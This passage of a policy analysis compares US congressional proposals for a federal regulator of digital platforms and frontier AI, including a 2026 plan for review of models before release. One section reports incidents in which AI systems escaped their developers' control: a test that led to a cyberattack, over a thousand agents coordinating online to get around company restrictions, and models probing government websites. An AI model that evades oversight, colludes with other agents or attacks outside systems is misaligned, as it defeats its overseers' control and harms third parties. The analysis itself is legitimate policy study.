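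This is much closer to what Altman had asked for, but the license conditions concern a developer's practices, and the framework does not clearly require the oversight body to approve each new model. It also sets no numerical threshold. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, wrote that Congress would need to define key elements before it could license AI developers. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but he and Hawley did not introduce a licensing bill in that Congress.

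The narrowest plan came in April 2024 from Mitt Romney of Utah, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine. Their framework dealt only with extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It applied to frontier models, the most capable of the time, and set an initial threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, more than developers were known to have used for any model then available. To be covered, a model above the threshold would also have to be broadly capable or intended for a sensitive field such as bioengineering.

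Developers would notify the government when they began developing such a model, protect it from theft and obtain a license before releasing it. The license could limit who received the model, so that a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have to know their customers. The four senators suggested a new agency as one option for overseeing these rules, along with the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a coordinating body. In December 2024, they and Senator Maggie Hassan turned the plan into a bill that gave the job to a new office in the Commerce Department.

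| Plan | Scope | Trigger | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet-Welch bill, May 2023 | Digital platforms, including some AI services | Acting as an online intermediary; designation for additional rules | Rules, investigations and fines, with no license |
| Warren-Graham bill, July 2023 | Online platforms | A platform's users and its owner's size, for the strictest rules | Licenses for the largest platforms, conduct bans and fines |
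| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | General-purpose AI models and high-risk uses | A model's sophistication or use, with no number | Licenses, audits and incident reporting |
| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework, April 2024 | Frontier models, for four extreme risks | 10^26 operations, plus broad capability or a sensitive purpose | License before release and checks on computing suppliers |

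The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would clearly have covered a company like OpenAI in 2023, but it is doubtful that the Bennet-Welch bill would have. The opposite is true of Facebook's news feed, which the Bennet-Welch bill would clearly have covered. The Romney group was planning for the next generation of models, so its threshold might have excluded every model on the market when it was published.

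### The letters to Schumer

In September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of closed meetings on AI with executives, researchers and advocates. Six days after the first meeting, Bennet (2023) wrote to him that "a new federal agency" was needed and proposed creating it through the Digital Platform Commission Act. Bennet repeated his argument that a regulator could keep up with the technology.

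The letter does not explain how a law written for platforms would apply to the companies that develop AI models, the obvious question for a meeting about AI. Schumer had not endorsed an agency, but he told Axios there was support for one in the room. Bennet acknowledged in the same report that some Republicans were hesitant.

In January 2024 Bennet, Welch, Warren and Graham again called for one agency to oversee the technology industry, without choosing between their two bills (Bennet, Welch and colleagues, 2024). Graham, a Republican, made the appeal bipartisan, unlike Bennet's bill. They argued that the companies that had harmed children and suppressed competition on social media stood to profit from AI as well, and that it would be "a mistake to fixate on AI" while ignoring the rest of the industry.

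Schumer did not take up the proposal. The AI roadmap that he and three other senators released in May 2024 left legislation to the existing committees and did not recommend a new regulator. The Senate referred the 2023 bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and it stayed there until it died at the end of that Congress in January 2025. AGORA lists it as defunct.

### One regulator or two

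The best argument for a single regulator is that platforms and AI are hard to separate. Google and Meta run major platforms and develop their own models. When someone fakes a candidate's voice, one service may generate the recording and another spread it. Altman told the senators that AI-generated content "still then spreads through social media". An agency responsible for only platforms or only AI could address only part of the problem, and each company could blame the other.

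Bennet and colleagues also warned that separate laws on privacy, competition and online safety would leave gaps, and that dividing enforcement among several agencies would let very rich companies exploit the differences. In his endorsement for the Office of Senator Michael Bennet, MacCarthy had welcomed the 2022 bill for similar reasons, as a step toward "a single independent agency".

Staffing is another reason to prefer a single agency. Blumenthal warned at the hearing that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around" any that lacked money and scientific expertise. Engineers who understand recommendation systems and language models are expensive, and two regulators would compete for them. A single agency could also keep regulating a product as it changed, so a chatbot that added shopping and group conversations would not have to move from one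 regulator to another.

The case for a separate AI regulator is that some dangers should be found before a model is released, when it has no public users and there is no platform to inspect. A platform regulator mainly looks at what happens when people use a service. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires secure facilities, access to classified information and specialists in biology and cybersecurity. Experience with data portability or social media design would be of little help.

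A combined agency might also neglect the rare but catastrophic risks of AI. The Commission would receive steady complaints about scams, account closures and children's safety. These problems have identifiable victims and create political pressure, unlike a model that might cause a catastrophe in two years. The agency would also face, from the start, the disputes over online speech that followed the 2022 and 2023 bills. Senators who might accept safety tests for frontier models could reject the whole plan because they did not trust the same commissioners to handle "disinformation".

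Montgomery's position is stronger for specific uses of AI than for general-purpose models. If a bank uses AI to reject loans or a hospital uses it to read scans, the agencies that already regulate banks and medical devices know more about the possible harm than any new body would. That is a good reason to leave many uses of AI to existing agencies. But one developer supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses in different industries, and no existing agency was responsible for testing the model itself.

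The argument for one regulator is strongest for recommendation systems, consumer chatbots and AI-generated content on social networks, because they involve the same companies and harms. It is much weaker for testing frontier models. A single commission could do both jobs if Congress gave it a separate technical division and authority over developers, whether or not they ran a platform. The 2023 bill provides neither, so even supporters of a single regulator would have had to rewrite it to cover the models that Altman wanted to license.

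## The 2026 proposal for review of frontier models before release

On September 23, 2026, Bennet and Welch released a plan for a Federal Digital Commission. According to the headlines of their press release, which Targeted News Service carried, the agency would conduct a "pre-clearance review" of frontier models, the most capable AI models, before they reach the public. It could pause the release of a model that lacked "necessary safeguards" and fine a company up to 15 percent of its previous year's global revenue, the same cap as in the earlier bills.

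The senators probably did not file a formal bill. They call the plan a "proposal" in their release, whereas Bennet's office used the word "introduces" when it announced the 2022 bill. Keith (2026), in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create 'Digital FCC'*, reported that the two had "reintroduced" the Digital Platform Commission Act. But Keith used the agency's old name and described its aims as consumer protection, competition and the public interest, which fits the 2023 bill better than the new plan. Neither the release nor Keith's article gives a bill number.

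### How a review could work

The headlines do not give a threshold for a frontier model, a deadline for the review, a test for "necessary safeguards" or a route of appeal, and they do not mention state AI laws. These terms would determine how strict the system would be.

"Pre-clearance" could describe two different systems. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless the agencies act. The separate power to pause a release suggests something closer to the merger system, because an agency that had to approve every model would have little need to pause one. If the Commission fell behind, a system like the FDA's would hold back every model awaiting review, while one like merger review would let companies release their models once the waiting period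 ended.

The standard for judging safeguards matters almost as much. A developer can prepare for a published list of requirements, such as testing whether the model can help with biological weapons or protecting the model against theft, but it can only guess at what a general standard requires. Under a general standard, the commissioners could also change their minds from one model to the next.

If the senators kept the 2023 bill's route of appeal, a court could lift a pause before deciding whether the pause was lawful. A developer could then publish its model's weights, the numerical values that make the model work, and a later ruling upholding the pause could not undo the release, since nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

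The penalty would deter established companies more than new ones. A laboratory with little revenue in the previous year would face only a small penalty for releasing a model without review, even if investors valued the laboratory at billions of dollars.

### From services to models

The 2023 bill covered only services already in use. Senator Michael Bennet's office complained that existing agencies had acted "reactively", and review before release takes that complaint much further. It would also require authority over developers, including those that run no platform.

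By the summer of 2026, the federal government was already controlling model releases without a law written for that purpose. On June 12, it issued an export control directive aimed at Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme."

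AI systems then got out of their developers' control in a series of incidents. In July an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent Altman 16 questions about it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Sen. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

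More disclosures followed in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists a fourth case in which an Anthropic model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. It also lists OpenAI's admission that its models had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day.

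These events explain the timing of the proposal, but its main remedy, a review just before release, would have come too late because the models escaped during testing. A week before the proposal, ARI (2026) published a coalition letter to Senate leaders that addressed this problem by asking for independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Public Knowledge, where Feld developed the original idea, signed the letter. The Commission could not prevent escapes like those in July unless it could also inspect models that a company was still testing or using in-house.

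### The rival plans

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a much stricter bill on the same day. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pause would last until the department had a full staff and clear rules, and that developers would then need a charter. The bill's threshold is a tenth of the one Romney's group chose in 2024. Outside estimates put even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above the bill's threshold.

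The Sanders bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor might argue that some models already in use do so. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Bennet and Welch's headlines mention neither a ban nor a general pause in development, and the penalty in their proposal is a fine.

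Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would give the intelligence agencies a larger role. An executive order already allowed companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. Warner's Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, would replace this with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Bill text that Warner's office (2026) published in July provides for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and testing before public release. A model would count as "frontier" if it performed well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health.

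That definition reflects how dangerous a model is better than a count of computing operations does. It would cover a small model that was unusually good at cyberattacks and exclude a large harmless one. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, and only the developer can do that early. A sensible law might use computing power to decide who must notify the government, and tests to decide which models need safeguards.

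Warner also joined Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii in proposing an AI Safety Board. Schatz told Grube (2026), in an interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that he wanted Congress to set rules before something "horrifying" happened.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took a more cautious approach. On October 7 she outlined six principles for legislation and executive action, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The principles would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Testing shows officials what a model can do, but stopping a release also requires the legal power to act on the results.

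The plan closest to Bennet and Welch's on that point came from a bipartisan group of senators. Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that the group might introduce a bill the following week. Their draft would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

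The fight over state laws may matter more to the outcome than the choice of agency. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response to Cantwell's framework from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced the state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Fifty separate reviews of the same model would make little sense, but a state that gave up its own law would be relying on the federal agency to do its job. A reasonable compromise would override state rules on pre-release testing once the federal system was working and leave the states' other AI laws alone.

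### Objections to approval before release

The most common worry is that the United States would slow down while China did not. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) called this one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. Its force against Bennet and Welch's proposal depends on the length of the review, since a 30-day wait would slow American companies far less than an open-ended one. The harder problem is that a foreign developer could publish its weights online without asking the Commission, and Americans could download them. An American review cannot prevent that, though it would still cover the American companies behind the summer's incidents.

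The James Madison Institute, a free-market policy group in Florida, had attacked a similar idea earlier in the year, when the White House was considering giving security agencies first access to new models. The institute saw this as requiring government approval and contrasted it with the administration's previous hands-off approach. But the events of June weaken the case for leaving things as they were. If officials are going to hold back models anyway, companies are better off with a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal.

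Another objection is that the government lacks the skill to judge these models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates models when developers volunteer them, has a budget of $15 million. Third Way, a center-left think tank, considers that too little for reliable and systematic assessment, but it responds by calling for mandatory vetting. More money would help, but a new commission might still take years to build a testing program. The commission could start reviewing models sooner if the center ran the tests and the commissioners made the decisions.

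Some would rather rely on the companies. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that commits participants to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. A day earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. But Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule. Third Way objects that a laboratory can withdraw from voluntary review at any time.

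Voluntary restraint also carries antitrust risk. In September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever the merits of that suit, a company is much safer legally if it delays a model on a regulator's order than by agreement with its rivals.

A developer might also argue that a model is speech and that the government may not require permission to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges struck down export licensing for encryption source code on this ground. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never ruled. The argument would be stronger for published weights than for a commercial service. The Commission could improve its chances in court by reviewing only what a model can do, such as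 break into computers, and not the opinions in its output. That would be easier for an agency that did not also regulate social media.

Even people sympathetic to the original bill have looked for alternatives. MacCarthy endorsed it in 2022, but Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, called for a better path than either industry self-regulation or strict approval before release. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, considered Congress unprepared and wanted a bipartisan commission, like the 9/11 Commission, to work out solutions. Baird would require independent reviewers inside the companies without waiting for the commission's findings. That interim step would do more to address accidents during testing than a review at release.

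### What the Supreme Court has changed

Two rulings since the 2023 bill affect how Congress would have to write the new Commission's powers. Under *Loper Bright* (2024), if a law said only "frontier model", a court would decide for itself what that meant. Congress could still expressly delegate that choice, for example by telling the Commission to set the threshold by rule and update it every year. Courts would then check whether the Commission had followed its instructions and explained its decision.

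The ruling matters less for the review itself, because whether a model can help someone attack a power grid is a question of fact, and courts still give agencies considerable leeway on technical findings that the evidence supports. Reusing the old text is riskier. A commission that tried to stretch "digital platform" to cover an unreleased model would probably lose in court, especially since the Court also expects Congress to clearly authorize powers of great economic importance.

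*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) is a bigger problem. The 2023 bill has no clause limiting the president's power to dismiss commissioners. Before the ruling, a court might have inferred some protection anyway, as the Supreme Court did for another commission in 1958. Now courts would probably strike down even an express clause for an agency that writes rules and imposes penalties.

Pre-clearance makes this loss of independence more serious than it was for the earlier bills. A president could press commissioners to approve a supporter's model or pause a critic's, and dismiss those who refused. Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier in September, so a commission under his control might approve everything. A president could also remove so many members that the agency lacked the three-member quorum required by the 2023 bill. That would either stop all releases or end the reviews, depending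 on which kind of pre-clearance Congress had chosen.

The ruling also narrows the difference between Bennet's commission and Sanders's department, since the president could dismiss the head of either. A commission would still have the advantage that members of both parties would see the evidence, and a dissenter could publish reasons for disagreeing before being dismissed. Firm deadlines, written decisions and quick access to a court would protect developers better than the commissioners' fixed terms. These safeguards would do less for the public if the agency were too lenient, because a court can lift an unjustified pause more easily than it can order one.

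### Prospects in December 2026

The proposal has little chance of becoming law soon. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September, and Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. The main obstacles remain after the November elections, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto legislation until his term ends in January 2029.

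The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce a bill in the next Congress even if they filed one in September. Bennet entered the 2026 race for governor of Colorado and would have to leave the Senate if he won. Welch, whose term runs until January 2029, could sponsor the plan alone.

Congress is more likely to grant the power to stop a release than to create the agency that Bennet and Welch want to exercise it. The bipartisan draft includes that power without requiring Republicans to accept a social media regulator, and it offers the industry relief from state laws. If Congress does act, it will more likely give the power to an existing agency or a small board than to a commission that also regulates platforms.
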